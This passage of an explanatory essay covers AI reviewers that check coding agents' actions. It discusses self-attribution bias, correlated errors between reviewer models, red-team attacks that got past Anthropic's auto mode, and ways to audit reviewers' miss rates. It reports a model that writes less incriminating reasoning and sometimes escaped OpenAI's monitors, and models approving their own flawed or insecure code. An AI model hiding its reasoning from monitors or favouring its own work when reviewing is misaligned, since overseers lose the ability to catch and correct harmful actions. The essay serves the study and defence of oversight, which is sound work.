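The danger is greatest when a model judges its own work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and then rate whether it was correct. When a model rated the code in a fresh conversation, it scored working code above faulty code 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code containing a planted security weakness. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

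A simple remedy for this problem is to show the reviewer the action in a new conversation. Auto mode and OpenAI's reviewer for Codex both decide separately from the agent's own work. Khullar and colleagues found that, in a new conversation, telling a model it had written the code made little difference.

A fresh conversation can't supply knowledge the model lacks, so a company might use a reviewer from another developer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are by comparing 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models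 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

These figures make it unsafe to assume that two reviewers fail independently. They don't show how much a second reviewer would add, because choosing the same wrong answer in an exam is different from missing the same harmful action. If each reviewer in the example missed 10% of harmful actions independently, one in 100 would get past both, but five in 100 would if the second missed half of what the first missed. Letting either reviewer raise an alarm could also nearly double the false alarms, to about 10,000 a day.

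Some evidence suggests that sharing a model does limited harm in practice. When OpenAI's code reviewer commented on code written entirely by Codex, authors changed the code 46% of the time, compared with 53% for human-written code. OpenAI takes this to mean that the reviewer works about equally well on both. However, the comparison covers only problems the reviewer noticed, so it would leave out any that Codex and the reviewer both missed.

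### When written reasoning reveals less

Some reviewers also read the reasoning an agent writes as it works towards an answer. This can reveal a bad plan before any action looks suspicious, provided the written reasoning reflects what the agent is doing.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests, it sometimes escaped detection by OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in technical documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

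OpenAI found this mostly in tests that instructed or pushed Astra to avoid detection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model that misbehaves less often but is harder to catch might still do less harm overall. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model has also become better at avoiding them. OpenAI concludes that it needs checks that don't depend on written reasoning.

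Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about its design, which other companies could extend until people can't read a model's reasoning at all.

Auto mode would be largely unaffected, because it judges actions without reading the agent's reasoning. It could still block a bulk deletion, for example. But it can't detect bad intentions behind harmless-looking actions, which readable reasoning might reveal. Anthropic therefore regards auto mode and reading the agent's reasoning as complementary. If written reasoning becomes less informative, companies will have to rely more on limits to what an agent can do.

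### Who checks the reviewer?

A company can easily measure its reviewer's false alarms. People could read 100 randomly chosen alarms in just over three hours and count how many were real.

Missed harm is much harder to measure. With only ten harmful actions among the almost 995,000 the reviewer allowed, a random audit of 300 would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

As with human reviewers, planting known errors works better, in a copy of the system where they can do no damage. If the reviewer misses 10 of 100 planted actions, its true miss rate is probably between about 5% and 17%. The planted actions must resemble the real actions of the company's agents, because Khullar and colleagues found that tests on fixed examples written by other models could make a self-reviewing model look much more reliable than it was.

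Outsiders can find weaknesses that the developer has overlooked. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with invented attacks and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic notes that the 7% figure applies only to those attacks.

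A few people can test an AI reviewer that handles a million actions, just as a factory can test a scale with a known weight without reweighing every parcel. Checking the reviewer therefore doesn't require an endless chain of reviewers above it.

### What people still have to do

Someone has to decide what an AI reviewer should block. Auto mode comes with more than 20 rules, and users can add their own, list the services they trust and make exceptions. OpenAI lets companies and individual users write their own policy for the Codex reviewer. The shop owner's policy might include "never send customer addresses to anyone except the courier".

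People also have to make clear what they have agreed to, for instance when the agent shows them a plan. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. The difference suggests that people use their judgement when they have a real choice to make, although plans may just need correcting more often.

The most serious actions still need a person's approval. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on. At a miss rate of 10%, an AI reviewer would catch about 900 of a thousand $20 mistakes, but a 10% chance of missing a mistake that would close the business is too high.

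Someone also has to respond to the alarms that matter, and that person needs the authority to stop the agents and enough time to find out what happened. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face attack and advised against stopping the test.

Keeping the rules up to date also takes human attention. If the shop changes couriers and nobody updates the reviewer's list, the reviewer will block every delivery to the new courier and may go on letting agents send customers' addresses to the old one.
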